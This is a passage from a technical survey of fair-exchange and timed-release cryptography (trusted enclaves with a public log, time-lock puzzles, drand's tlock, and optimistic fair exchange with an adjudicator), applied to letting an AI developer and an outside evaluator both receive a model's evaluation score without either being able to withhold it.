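4. The two sides compute the score jointly, outside the enclaves, with a cryptographic protocol that is secure with abort. Each side enters its secret data and its key half. The protocol checks the key halves against the commitments and outputs the score encrypted under the whole key.
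5. Each side sends the other its half of the token. Either side can now post the whole token.
6. Each side gives its enclave the encrypted score, the token and the proof of posting. The enclave checks the token against the hash, the proof against the board's public key and the entry number against the window. If all three are correct, it decrypts the score.

The commitments in step 2 stop a cheater from entering a different key half in the joint computation from the one its enclave holds.

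### Why each side holds half of the token

If the token were a single number that both sides knew from the start, the developer could exploit the fact that step 4 is only secure with abort. It could obtain the encrypted score, quit before the evaluator received a copy, then post the token and open the score. The evaluator would see the token on the board but would have no encrypted score to open.

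With a split token, the evaluator keeps its half until it has the encrypted score. A developer who quits during step 4 may have the ciphertext but cannot work out the evaluator's half from the hash.

| When the cheater stops | What the cheater may hold | Who learns the score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3, setting up the enclaves | Its own data | Nobody, because no score exists |
| Step 4, the joint computation | The encrypted score and half of the token | Nobody |
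| Step 5, after receiving the other half but before sending its own | The encrypted score and the whole token | Both if the cheater posts the token in the window, otherwise nobody |
| After both halves have changed hands | The same | Both, because the honest side can post the token |
| After the posting | The score | Both |

If the cheater keeps its half in step 5, the honest side has to watch the board until the window closes. The honest side has already sent its own half, so the cheater could wait for it to stop watching and then post the token. A token posted in the last valid position still opens the result for both sides, because the enclave checks where the token appeared, not when its owner read it.

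The window is a range of log entry numbers, so the enclaves don't need clocks. But other users' entries also use up the window, so on a busy public log a narrow one could close before an honest party manages to post, and neither side would get the score. Widening the window makes this less likely but gives a cheater longer to decide.

### A version without enclaves

Choudhuri and colleagues also describe a protocol that replaces the enclaves with witness encryption, which encrypts a message under a statement instead of a key. Anyone who has a proof of the statement can decrypt the message. Here the statement is that the token appears on the board within the window, so anyone with the proof of posting can decrypt the score on any computer.

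The witness encryption constructions known in 2017 relied on multilinear maps, a cryptographic tool far too slow for practical use, so Choudhuri and colleagues present this version only to show that such a protocol can exist. The usual definition of witness encryption is also too weak for this protocol because it guarantees secrecy only if the statement is false. Here the statement is always true, since a valid proof exists even if nobody has obtained it yet. Choudhuri and colleagues close this gap by allowing only one possible proof for each position in the window, which requires a board with only one valid signature per entry. Certificate Transparency logs use ordinary signatures, so they would need a stronger form of witness encryption.

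A committee can serve a similar purpose. In *Blockchains Enable Non-Interactive MPC*, Goyal, Masserova and colleagues use eWEB, which has a blockchain's operators jointly store a secret and release it to anyone who meets a stated condition. No single operator learns the secret. But eWEB sends it privately to the user who requests it, so a fair release would need a condition that both parties can meet, such as the posting of a token they can both read. The parties would also have to trust that not too many operators collude.

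### The prototype and the shortcut

Choudhuri and colleagues built their prototype with Intel's SGX enclaves and SPDZ-2, a software package for joint computation, and used Bitcoin's test network as the board. A Bitcoin transaction could carry 40 bytes of arbitrary data, exactly enough for their 320-bit token. In the sample computation, one party searched for a number in the other's list of up to 1,000 entries.

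Making the joint computation fair added three encryption operations, which took a fraction of a second with up to six parties. Checking the posting and decrypting the result took an enclave about 0.04 seconds, and starting the first enclave took about 1.2 seconds. The published table gives no unit, but seconds seem likely. These figures exclude the slower preparation phase of SPDZ-2 and the wait for the board. The enclave requires six consecutive Bitcoin blocks as proof, which take about an hour on the main network.

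An hour is a short wait for an evaluation result. The main obstacle is the joint computation, because running a large AI model on thousands of prompts takes vastly more work than searching a list of 1,000 numbers. In practice, the model would have to run inside an enclave, where a hardware breach would do more damage. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the enclaves can destroy only fairness if the computation itself is cryptographic. If an enclave runs the evaluation, the attacker can also steal the weights and questions or falsify the score.

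When both sides follow the protocol, they can skip the posting. The joint computation produces a second copy of the score, encrypted under another key, and each side holds half of that key. After exchanging the token halves, the two sides exchange these key halves and open the second copy. If the developer takes the evaluator's key half and then stops responding, the evaluator has the whole token and can still post it. The evaluator must therefore start the shortcut early enough to leave time for a posting before the window closes.

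The shortcut also leaves no public trace. Parties who want outsiders to know that a run finished should post something anyway.

### Paul and Shrivastava's attack

Paul and Shrivastava (2019), in *Efficient fair multiparty protocols using blockchain and trusted hardware*, found that fairness is lost if the joint computation can return a wrong output. Suppose the developer manipulates the computation to give itself a good ciphertext and the evaluator a corrupted one. The evaluator does not notice and sends its half of the token. The developer then posts the token and reads the score. The evaluator's enclave accepts the token and the proof of posting but cannot decrypt the corrupted ciphertext.

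The slides for the talk *Efficient and Fair MPC using Blockchain and Trusted Hardware* trace the problem to the token, which the protocol generates independently of the ciphertext. A valid token shows that a posting took place, but not that both sides hold the same encrypted score.

Their repair drops the token and posts the ciphertext itself. Each enclave opens a ciphertext only with proof that this exact ciphertext was posted. If the developer posts the good ciphertext, the evaluator can copy it from the board. If the developer posts a corrupted one, the proof does not match the good copy, so the developer's enclave will not open that copy. Splitting a token is also no longer necessary, since a party that never received the ciphertext can find it on the board.

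The attack does not refute the original theorem, because Choudhuri and colleagues assume a joint computation that cannot return wrong outputs. It matters because guaranteeing this takes a lot of computation, normally for commitments and zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true). Paul and Shrivastava report that their design is several orders of magnitude more efficient because it needs neither. However, the repair guarantees only fairness, so if the computation goes wrong, both sides may open the same wrong score.

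The 2017 prototype had a partial defence that the written protocol lacks. Each enclave first tried to decrypt its owner's ciphertext, and released its half of the token only if the result had the right format and length. This check should catch a corrupted ciphertext, but not one that decrypts to a false score.

Correctness checks can also introduce flaws. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (2026) describes attacks on joint-computation protocols that postpone their consistency checks. It demonstrates how one cheating party can break the privacy of Fantastic Four, a four-party protocol, and also lists Trident, a protocol meant to be fair, as insecure. The affected protocols involve three or four parties, so the attacks do not carry over directly to a two-party evaluation.

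If an attested enclave computes the score, it can protect against mismatched copies more simply by signing the ciphertext. The evaluator can then check the signature before giving up its half of the token.

### Who runs the board

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest posting to existing Certificate Transparency logs. A party could hide the token in a request for a website certificate and send it to Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that submits its certificates to a public log. Kaptchuk (2020), in *New Applications of Public Ledgers*, argues that the operator of such a log is unlikely to interfere, because it cares about certificates, not the computation using its log.

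That argument depends on who operates the log. Kaptchuk's example of a log operator is Google, which was also the developer in the 2026 evaluation pilots. A dishonest operator could give the developer a valid proof of posting while hiding the entry from the evaluator, and only the developer would then see the score. The enclave should therefore require signatures from independent witnesses in addition to the proof. It should also reject a log's promise to add an entry later, since the developer could use the promise to open the score before anyone else could see the token.

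Bitcoin has no single operator, but its proofs of posting can be forged at considerable expense. A developer who knows the whole token could compute the six blocks in private and show them to its enclave without publishing them. Choudhuri and colleagues put the cost in July 2017 at about $28,000 per block, or roughly $170,000 for six. A company with a major product launch at stake might well pay that for a private look. As a defence, Choudhuri and colleagues propose a time limit, enforced by a trusted clock in the enclave, which would force the forger to match the speed of the whole Bitcoin network. The enclave would then again need a clock that the host cannot manipulate.

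### Parties who do not share one ledger

*How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) considers organisations that keep records on private ledgers, for example for legal reasons. An outsider may be unable to read such a ledger and has little reason to trust proofs from operators it did not choose.

Suppose a regulator joins the evaluation, and each pair of parties shares a ledger that the third party cannot read. Each party's enclave opens the score after receiving tokens from all three. The developer posts its token on the ledger it shares with the regulator but not on the one it shares with the evaluator. If the other two parties post on both of their ledgers, the regulator can collect all three tokens but the evaluator can collect only two. Ensuring that a token appears on every ledger or on none is much like the original fairness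 problem.

Gaddam and colleagues solve this with a two-party tool called synchronizable exchange. Two parties load it with data in advance. One of them can later trigger it by presenting required information, and both then receive the output along with that information. The developer, evaluator and regulator split the score into three shares and need all three to read it. The developer starts with share 1, the evaluator with share 2 and the regulator with share 3.

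The developer can get share 2 only by presenting share 1, which the evaluator then receives. To get share 3, the developer or the evaluator must present shares 1 and 2 in an exchange with the regulator, who then has all three. By that point the evaluator also has shares 1 and 2, so it can start its own exchange with the regulator to get share 3. At the end, any honest party with all three shares sends them to the others.

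The method works even if any two of the three parties (developer, evaluator and regulator) cheat. The developer and the evaluator need enclaves, but the regulator only needs to read the ledgers it shares with them. If all three are honest, they never have to use the ledgers. With only two parties, the method still requires a ledger that both can use, so it does not help a developer and an evaluator who cannot agree on one.

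### An evaluation with one enclave and a board

The original protocol requires an enclave on each side. According to Gaddam and colleagues, later work showed that one is enough for two parties. They credit this to Sinha, Gaddam and Kumaresan (2019), in *LucidiTEE*, and sketch a version that suits an evaluation well:

1. The developer hosts the enclave, and both sides send it their secrets. The evaluator also supplies a public encryption key.
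2. The enclave computes the score and gives the developer a copy that only the evaluator can decrypt.
3. The developer posts this copy on the board and shows the enclave the proof of posting.
4. The enclave reveals the score to the developer. The evaluator takes its copy from the board and decrypts it.

In the one-enclave arrangements without a board, the developer could block the evaluator's copy of the score, or the evaluator could take the score and refuse to send a receipt. The board's proof replaces that receipt, and the evaluator cannot withhold the proof. The evaluator needs no special hardware, and the weights can stay in the developer's building.

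The encrypted score stays on the board permanently, so anyone who later steals the evaluator's key can read it. A fresh key for each run would limit the damage, as would a ledger that only the two sides and an adjudicator can read.

LucidiTEE also lets the parties set rules that depend on how their data has been used before. An evaluator could use such a rule to allow only one run per question set, or to require its consent for a second run.

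These protocols don't force a party to open the score. In the one-enclave version, a developer who expects a bad result can choose not to post the ciphertext. The developer has to decide without seeing the score, though it may be able to guess it. If the log has an entry for the start of the run, anyone reading it can see that no result followed.

In the two-enclave version, the second side to send its half of the token has the same choice. It can hold its half while the window is open, wait for other news about the model, and then decide whether both sides or neither will see the score. If the main worry is that a developer will hide a failure, the developer should send its half first.

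## Time-lock puzzles and drand for release on a set date

With a bulletin board, a party can still wait for other news about the model and then decide whether anyone will see the score. Timed release removes that choice. The enclave encrypts the score so that it becomes readable after a chosen time, even if neither party cooperates. Either the reader must first complete a long calculation, or a group of outsiders publishes the key on schedule. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described both methods in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996).

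### Squaring a number many times

Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another, so that adding computers wouldn't shorten the delay. The simplest puzzle, which encrypts the score with a short key and lets the reader try every key, doesn't meet this requirement. A thousand computers can search a thousand times faster than one, so the delay would depend on the reader's budget.

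In their puzzle, the creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, then publishes n, a starting number a and a count t. The reader squares a, divides the result by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with each new remainder until they have done t squarings. The last remainder hides the key to the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the squarings can't be divided among several computers. Several processors can share the work inside a single squaring, but this helps only a little.

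The creator can take a shortcut because they know p and q. Squaring t times raises a to the power 2ᵗ, and the powers of a modulo n repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) steps if a and n have no common factor. The creator can therefore replace 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is a far smaller exponent. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without p and q.

Take p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220. Let a = 2 and t = 10. The reader's ten squarings give

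4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

The third value is 3 because 16² = 256, which is 3 more than 253. If the key is 100, the creator publishes 100 + 71 = 171, and the reader subtracts 71 to recover it. The creator gets 71 by computing 2¹⁴⁴ modulo 253, where the exponent 144 is the remainder when 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is divided by 220.

The shortcut saves almost no work for ten squarings, but for a million it reduces the exponent to 56, and the creator gets the answer, 163, in about 30 steps. Anyone can factor 253, so a real puzzle uses an n with hundreds of digits.

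In an evaluation, the enclave would choose the primes, lock the score and erase the primes. This needs no trusted clock or outside network. But the delay starts only when somebody starts computing, and their computer has to run until the puzzle is solved. Rivest and colleagues considered the puzzles best suited to delays of under a month, and preferred trusted agents where the exact release time matters.

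### LCS35

In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle, LCS35, to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He wanted it to take another 35 years to solve, so he required about 80 trillion squarings. Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that a computer of the time could do about 3,000 squarings per second, and that he assumed speeds would rise 13-fold by 2012 and another fivefold after that.

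Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019, 15 years early, on a consumer Intel chip. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives his computing time as three and a half years, while Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), give it as three years and three months. A team using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a single task, finished on 10 May 2019 after only two months.

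According to the slides, Fabrot's computer averaged about 780,000 squarings per second, four times the speed Rivest had forecast for 2034. The FPGA averaged about 15 million, nearly 80 times the forecast. Neither had found a way to avoid the squarings. Rivest said that each squaring had become much faster than he predicted.

Rivest set a successor puzzle in 2019. It requires 2⁵⁶ squarings with a 3,072-bit n, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). The 2019 FPGA would need about 150 years for that many squarings, even ignoring the larger n, but MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* states only that the puzzle should take at least 15 years.

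The speed gap between the two winning machines matters more for an evaluation than 20 years of hardware progress, because an evaluation would need a delay of days or weeks. The two machines ran in the same year, and one was about 20 times as fast as the other.

### Timed commitments and gradual release

The recipient of a plain puzzle cannot tell whether it contains anything without solving it. Dan Boneh and Moni Naor addressed this in *Timed Commitments* (2000). The committing party can open a timed commitment at any time, like an ordinary one. If it refuses, the recipient can force the commitment open with a known number of squarings. To prove in advance that this will work, the committing party publishes the values reached after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on squarings, and proves that each follows from the one before without revealing the modulus's factors. A puzzle of a trillion squarings needs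 only about 40 such proofs.

Benny Pinkas's *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* (2003) uses a variant of the time-lock puzzle to release a jointly computed result gradually. Each party first receives its result in locked form, with a check that the lock contains the right values. The parties then take turns sending hints, and each hint halves the number of squarings the recipient would need to unlock the result alone. If one party quits, both can still compute the result, and the quitter is at most one hint ahead.

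The halving protocol between two enclaves works on the same principle, but uses clocks to enforce the wait. With puzzles, the wait also depends on the speed of each party's machine. Suppose the developer quits when it needs 2³⁹ more squarings and the evaluator needs 2⁴⁰. At Fabrot's speed, the evaluator would get the score in 16 days, while a developer with the 2019 FPGA would get it in 10 hours. If the developer quit ten hints earlier, it would wait 14 months and the evaluator 46 years.

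The evaluator cannot see what hardware the developer owns, so it cannot correct for the difference between their hardware. Gradual release using time-lock puzzles therefore seems a poor choice when one party is a large AI company and the other is a small institute.

### How tlock uses drand

The other method replaces the calculation with agents who publish keys on schedule. In one version by Rivest and colleagues, each agent prepares a pair of keys for every future date. It publishes the encryption keys immediately and each decryption key on the matching date. A sender splits the message key into shares and encrypts each share for a different agent, so that nobody can read the message early without corrupting several agents.

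The drawback is the size of the list of keys, which Rivest and colleagues calculated would be 3.6 megabytes for one key per day over fifty years. At the same key size, one key every three seconds over the same period would take about 105 gigabytes. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a committee for sealed votes that avoids such a list, but its members receive shares of a new key for every ballot.

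tlock needs neither a list of keys nor any contact with the agents before the release. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) built *tlock* on drand, a public service that produces random numbers. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs drand, and its members hold shares of one secret signing key. At each round, the members sign the round number with their shares. Once enough of these partial signatures exist, anyone can combine them into a single group signature. tlock uses the signature on a future round number as the decryption key for messages locked until that round.

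The method relies on a pairing, a function e that takes two points on elliptic curves and satisfies e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)ˣʸ. Let s be the group's secret, G a fixed point and P = sG the group's public key. Let H be the point that the round number hashes to. The group's signature on the round is then sH. To lock a message, the sender picks a random number k, publishes U = kG and hides the message key with

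e(H, P)ᵏ = e(H, G)ˢᵏ = e(sH, U).

The sender can compute the left side immediately because it knows k. Everyone else has to wait for the signature sH, which they need to compute the right side.

This works only if the sender knows in advance what the group will sign. In drand's older design, each signature also covered the previous one, so nobody could know the message in advance. drand (2023) announced a chain called quicknet, which has been running since 23 August 2023. It signs only the round number and completes a round every 3 seconds.

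The League of Entropy's own pages give different figures for its size. drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives 15 independent organisations, while the League's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* gives more than twenty. The founders include Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. The last published threshold, from July 2023, is 11 of 21 nodes. The rules require more than half of the nodes, so a 15-node network would need at least 8.

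Quicknet replaced fastnet, a chain that started in March 2023. Romailler (2023) explains in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that fastnet's signatures did not comply with an upcoming internet standard, and the League voted to shut it down. The League planned to reduce the committee to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8, stop the chain in December 2023 and have the members delete their key shares. drand later told users to stop using fastnet by 31 October 2024. Once the shares are deleted, nobody can open a message locked to a fastnet round after the chain's last one.

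### Locking an evaluation result

An enclave evaluation could use tlock as follows.

1. Before the run, the developer and the evaluator write a release round into their signed promise to publish, along with quicknet's public key.
2. The enclave runs the test and writes the result into a record of fixed length. A pass, a fail and an error message all take up the same number of bytes, so the length reveals nothing.
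3. The enclave locks the record to the release round, signs the ciphertext and sends it to the transparency log over an encrypted channel.
4. When the enclave has the log's proof of inclusion, it sends the ciphertext to both parties and shuts down.
5. When quicknet signs the release round, anyone can open the result.

The parties can calculate the round for a release date by counting forward from a round whose time is known. The prize-draw website *Random winners anyone can check* assigned round 34,468,412 to 10:50 UTC on 2 December 2026. A release at 09:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 comes 7,683,000 seconds later, or 2,561,000 rounds, so the parties would choose round 37,029,412.

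The log has to receive the ciphertext first. If a developer who hosts the enclave got its copy first, it could block the other copies, read the score on 1 March and publish it only if it was good. The channel to the log is encrypted so that the developer cannot extract the ciphertext from the traffic. Once the log has the ciphertext, the developer can no longer withhold the result, and it has not yet seen the score.

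The host can still kill the enclave before it sends the ciphertext. The host does not know the score at that point, but it can guess and crash the runs it expects to go badly. The enclave can make guessing harder by sending the ciphertext at a fixed time after the start, however long the test took.

The host could also pause the enclave for weeks and see how the model fares elsewhere before letting the run finish. The log should therefore reject ciphertexts that arrive after the release round. The enclave cannot enforce this deadline by checking drand itself, because a signature proves only that a certain time has passed, and the host can hide newer signatures.

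Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) deal with a similar escape in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. They use quicknet to choose which questions the owner of a private benchmark must show to auditors. The owner registers hashes of all its questions with several independent servers, and the random value from a round a few seconds later selects the sample. The owner sees the selection immediately, so it can abandon a draw that includes flawed questions and blame a server failure. If 10 of 1,000 questions are flawed and the sample is 10%, the owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw, and 88% if it can make up to five draws and hide the ones it abandons.

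To prevent this, the auditors first agree with the owner on a name for the audit, and later ask every server what the owner registered under that name. If the owner registered a draw but did not fully disclose the sample, the owner fails the audit. Karamuk and colleagues accept that an honest owner can then fail because of a real server failure. An evaluation could similarly count a run as a fail if its start was logged but there is no ciphertext by the deadline, as long as the evaluator cannot cause this.

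To prevent withholding, the delay only has to last until the ciphertext has reached the log and both parties. Ten minutes, or 200 rounds, should be plenty. A longer delay can have other uses, such as giving the developer time to fix a problem before the public hears of it, but it leaves more time for something to go wrong with the lock.

### Early opening

drand's *Security Model* acknowledges that anyone who controls a threshold of nodes can compute all future signatures. The colluders could do this privately and leave no trace. With a threshold of 11, a developer that ran one node would need ten accomplices. It would gain advance knowledge of its score, which might be valuable before a launch or a share sale, but it could not remove the ciphertext from the log.

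The parties also have to trust organisations that have not joined yet. The League periodically reshares its secret, which can add new members and change the threshold while the public key stays the same. Resharing makes it less useful for an attacker to break into members slowly over time, because shares from different periods cannot be combined. But a threshold of former members who all kept their shares from the same period could still reconstruct the secret.

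The software is a further risk. McClurg (2025) reports in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that a version released in June 2024 let one operator issue commands on behalf of the others. A rogue operator could have repeatedly reshared the key, expelling other nodes and lowering the threshold each time, until it held the whole secret. A League member reported the flaw in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg says many people would have noticed an attack and nobody carried one out on a major network.

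### Permanent loss and quantum computers

A temporary outage only delays the release, but a permanent shutdown destroys every result still locked, as fastnet showed. Publishing the secret key at shutdown would prevent the loss but open all of those results at once.

Quicknet's record is good. The tlock researchers' slides, hosted by the cryptographers' association IACR, report 100% uptime for drand's main network since its launch in 2020. drand's funding is less reassuring. Filecoin, a storage network, granted it $120,000 in 2026, and a further Filecoin grant provided $31,000 for relays and resharing. Karma, a site that tracks such grants, lists maintenance milestones through the end of 2026. Filecoin needs drand to produce blocks, so it has a strong reason to keep paying, but a ten-year lock would depend on that funding continuing.

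The enclave could include a second copy of the result, locked with a time-lock puzzle, in case drand shuts down. The puzzle's difficulty is hard to set because computers run at different speeds. A puzzle that would take the 2019 FPGA 90 days to solve would take Fabrot's computer almost five years. A copy left in escrow with an adjudicator would be quicker to open, but the parties would have to trust the adjudicator not to open it before the release date.

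A large quantum computer could also open the lock early. Minh and Khuong (2025) note in *Post-Quantum Secure Decentralized Random Number Generation Protocol with Two Rounds of Communication* that threshold schemes of drand's general type rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which such a computer could solve. It could then derive the group's secret from the public key. It could also open time-lock puzzles early by factoring the modulus n. This hardly matters for a result that becomes public within weeks, but it matters more for a lock meant to last decades.

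### Results that should stay restricted

Nobody can cancel a timed release once the ciphertext is in a public log. This stops a developer from hiding an embarrassing score, but some results would be dangerous to publish. An evaluation might show that a model gives working instructions for a weapon, or reveal a security flaw that the developer has not fixed by the release date. Thieves could use even a bare score to decide which unreleased model is worth stealing.

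The parties can reduce this risk by locking only the score and leaving out the model's answers. They can also have the enclave encrypt one copy of the result for the developer and another for the evaluator before applying the time lock. On the release date, anyone can open the time lock, but only the two parties can read the result. Neither can keep the result from the other, and the public can see that a result exists.

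With the second layer, the public depends on at least one party to disclose the result, and both might agree to withhold it. The quantum threat also becomes more serious because the inner encryption has to protect the result for as long as the log exists, so it should use a method designed to resist quantum computers.

The parties could instead give a neutral body the power to stop a release, for example by having it hold part of the key. The body could then block a release if a danger emerged that nobody foresaw when the parties chose the date. But it could also block a result that was merely embarrassing, and if it lost its part of the key, nobody would ever see the score.

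## Optimistic fair exchange with an adjudicator who acts only in disputes

In optimistic fair exchange, the two parties directly swap what they owe each other. An adjudicator acts only if one of them stops, and then either completes the exchange or cancels it for both. This is a much smaller role than that of a neutral body that holds part of the key to every score, which has to be available for every evaluation and can block any release.

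### Why two parties need a third

Suppose the developer and the evaluator each hold half of the key to an encrypted score and want to swap halves. Whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, describes a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi that no sequence of messages removes this risk. The proof works back from the end of the protocol, like the contract-signing argument that Pass and colleagues start from. The evaluator would send the message that completes the transfer of its half only if it already had the developer's half, but it could then quit with both halves instead.

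In *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999), Pagnia and Gärtner derived the same conclusion from a theorem about computer networks. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure guarantees that a group of computers will agree when even one of them may crash. A fair exchange would produce such an agreement between two parties, because either both must conclude that it succeeded or both must conclude that it failed.

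Tamper-proof hardware does not remove the need for a third party. *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules*, by Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues, studies secure chips that trust one another but, like two enclaves in an evaluation, have to communicate through hosts that can drop messages. Even if the network has a known maximum delay, no deterministic algorithm can solve fair exchange when half of the hosts may be dishonest, which in a two-party evaluation means just one host. The halving protocol of Pass and colleagues avoids this limit by accepting enormous waits, and the protocol of Choudhuri and colleagues uses a public board as the third party.

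### Exchange, abort and resolve

The simplest third party collects both items, checks them and forwards them, so it has to be online for every exchange. In 1997, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed using the third party only when something goes wrong. Early protocols of this kind relied on time limits. A long limit could leave one side waiting for days, and a short one could let the other side cheat when the network was slow.

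Asokan, Shoup and Waidner removed the time limits in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (1998). Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange her signature on an electronic cheque for his on an airline ticket. A slightly simplified version of the protocol follows.

1. Alice and Bob each send a description that will let the other recognise the promised signature without revealing it.
2. Alice picks a random number and sends Bob her signature in escrow, which means encrypted so that only the third party can open it. A label on the escrow contains a fingerprint of the number and the description of what Bob owes her.
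3. Bob checks the escrow and sends Alice his own signature in escrow, labelled with the same fingerprint.
4. Alice sends her signature.
5. Bob sends his.

If Alice and Bob both follow the protocol, the third party takes no part in the exchange. If Bob's escrow doesn't arrive in step 3, Alice can ask the third party to abort. She has to send her random number with the request, so Bob cannot cancel in her name. If Alice's signature doesn't arrive in step 4, Bob can ask the third party to resolve. He sends her escrow and his own signature, and the third party opens the escrow only if his signature matches the label. If Bob's signature doesn't arrive in step 5, Alice can ask the third party to resolve in the same way, using his escrow and her random number.

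The answer depends on what the third party has already recorded about the exchange:

| Request | No earlier request | Alice has aborted | Bob has resolved | Alice has resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice aborts | Records the abort | Confirms the abort | Gives Alice Bob's signature | Refuses |
| Bob resolves | Stores Bob's signature and opens Alice's | Refuses | Opens Alice's signature again | Opens Alice's signature |
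| Alice resolves | Rules out a later abort and opens Bob's signature | Refuses | Opens Bob's signature | Opens Bob's signature again |

Without these records, Alice could cheat after step 3. She could abort, wait for the third party to turn Bob away, then ask for a resolution and collect his signature. The third party therefore has to handle requests one at a time and let the first decide the outcome for both sides. Asokan and colleagues note that in principle it should keep the records forever, although in practice it could eventually delete old ones. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture that a third party needs at least storage that survives crashes and the ability to answer every request eventually.

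Neither side ever has to wait for the other, because either can stop waiting and get a final answer from the third party. This property, called timeliness, adds few messages, since according to *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024), an optimistic exchange needs at least three messages on a network with unpredictable delays.

### Verifiable escrow

In step 2, Bob has to know that the escrow contains the right value even though he cannot open it. Asokan and colleagues achieve this with repeated coin flips. Let s be the secret value that completes Alice's signature. In each repetition, Alice picks a random mask, encrypts it for the third party and commits to the result. Bob then flips a coin.

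- If it lands heads, Alice reveals how she made the mask and the ciphertext, and Bob checks her work.
- If it lands tails, she gives him the ciphertext and the sum of the mask and s. Bob can check the sum against the public description of s, but he cannot extract s without the mask. The third party can decrypt the mask and subtract it.

A false escrow escapes detection at each coin flip with probability one half, so it goes undetected through all 40 flips about once in a trillion attempts. Asokan and colleagues report about 4 kilobytes of traffic for one common family of signatures and 7 for another.

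An escrow needs less computation if it leaves out the coin flips. The sender encrypts the item for the third party and signs a statement that the contents are correct. Pagnia and colleagues call such an item weakly generatable, because the third party may fail to produce it but can then identify the cheater. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998) calls the result weak fairness, where the honest side gets evidence for a later dispute instead of the item. A seller might accept that evidence and sue for the price, but an evaluator would still have no score.

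An attested enclave can provide an efficient escrow with a stronger guarantee. The agreed program creates and signs the escrow, so the recipient can rely on the contents without any coin flips. This guarantee depends on the hardware being secure, since an attacker who broke into the enclave could sign an escrow containing nothing useful.

### Abuse-free contract signing

After step 3, Alice can go to the third party and either complete the exchange or cancel it. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* (1999), were concerned that she could prove to Carol that Bob has committed himself while Alice is still free to leave, and use his offer to get better terms from Carol. They call a protocol abuse-free if neither party can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power to complete or cancel the contract.

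In an evaluation, the first evaluator might have committed to certifying whatever score the enclave produced. If the developer could prove to a second evaluator that this commitment existed and that the developer could still cancel, it might use that proof to bargain for an easier test.

Garay and colleagues prevent such proofs with a private contract signature. Alice encrypts either 1 or 2 for the third party and proves to Bob that one of two statements is true, without revealing which:

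- the ciphertext contains 1, and its maker can sign as Alice; or
- the ciphertext contains 2, and its maker can sign as Bob.

Bob knows that he did not make the proof, so it must have come from Alice. Carol learns nothing from it because Bob could have made it himself. Alice or the third party can later turn it into an ordinary signature by proving that the ciphertext contains 1. In a normal signing, each side sends a private signature and then each converts its own, which takes four messages in total.

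The method needs 32 exponentiations, the main unit of work in this kind of cryptography, whatever the security level. The coin-flip escrow needs 84 for 40 flips. With the private signature, Alice can still choose between completing and cancelling after Bob's first message, but she cannot convince anyone else that she has this choice.

### From signatures to secure computation

Christian Cachin and Jan Camenisch extended the optimistic approach from exchanging existing items to computing new ones. Their protocol in *Optimistic Fair Secure Computation* (2000) lets two parties compute a function of their secret inputs, and a partly trusted third party takes part only if one of them misbehaves or communication fails. The computation stays fair for the honest party no matter when the other stops, and the protocol needs no bound on message delays. In an evaluation, the adjudicator therefore does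 not have to run the test or see the weights and questions.

Later designs reduced the computation needed by people who trade often. *Usable optimistic fair exchange*, by Alptekin Küpçü and Lysyanskaya, describes a protocol for file-sharing networks, where users swap many file blocks with strangers. The protocol uses computationally intensive cryptography once per trading partner instead of once per block, and it treats receiving a payment for a file as a fair outcome. Money is a poor substitute for a missing safety score, but a deposit that the evaluator could claim would give the other party a financial reason not to withhold the score.

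*Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (2026) uses optimistic fair exchange for withdrawals. A customer withdraws an electronic coin and gives the machine a signed receipt, and the bank intervenes only if one of them fails to deliver. The receipt shows that a withdrawal took place but does not identify the coin. Similarly, the adjudicator in an evaluation can handle the keys and receipts without ever receiving the encrypted score.

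### A silent developer, message by message

The following design adapts the method of Asokan and colleagues to an enclave hosted by the developer. Before the run, both parties sign an agreement that names the adjudicator and sets a deadline two weeks after the test. The keys in this example are numbers from 0 to 99 to keep the arithmetic simple, but real keys would be far longer.

1. The enclave computes a score of 61. It picks two random numbers, 38 for the developer and 85 for the evaluator. They add up to 123, and dropping the hundreds gives the key, 23. The encrypted score is 61 + 23 = 84.
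2. The enclave encrypts each share of the key for the adjudicator. The label on each escrow gives the run number, both parties' names, the deadline and the party that may request the share.
3. The enclave gives the developer the encrypted score (84), the developer's share (38) and the escrow containing the evaluator's share. The developer confirms to the enclave that it has them.
4. The enclave sends the evaluator the encrypted score (84), the evaluator's share (85) and the escrow containing the developer's share, all over an encrypted channel. It adds a signed statement that the developer has confirmed step 3.
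5. The evaluator sends the developer a signed receipt.
6. The developer sends its share. The evaluator now has the key and reads the score.
7. The evaluator sends its own share, and the developer reads the score.

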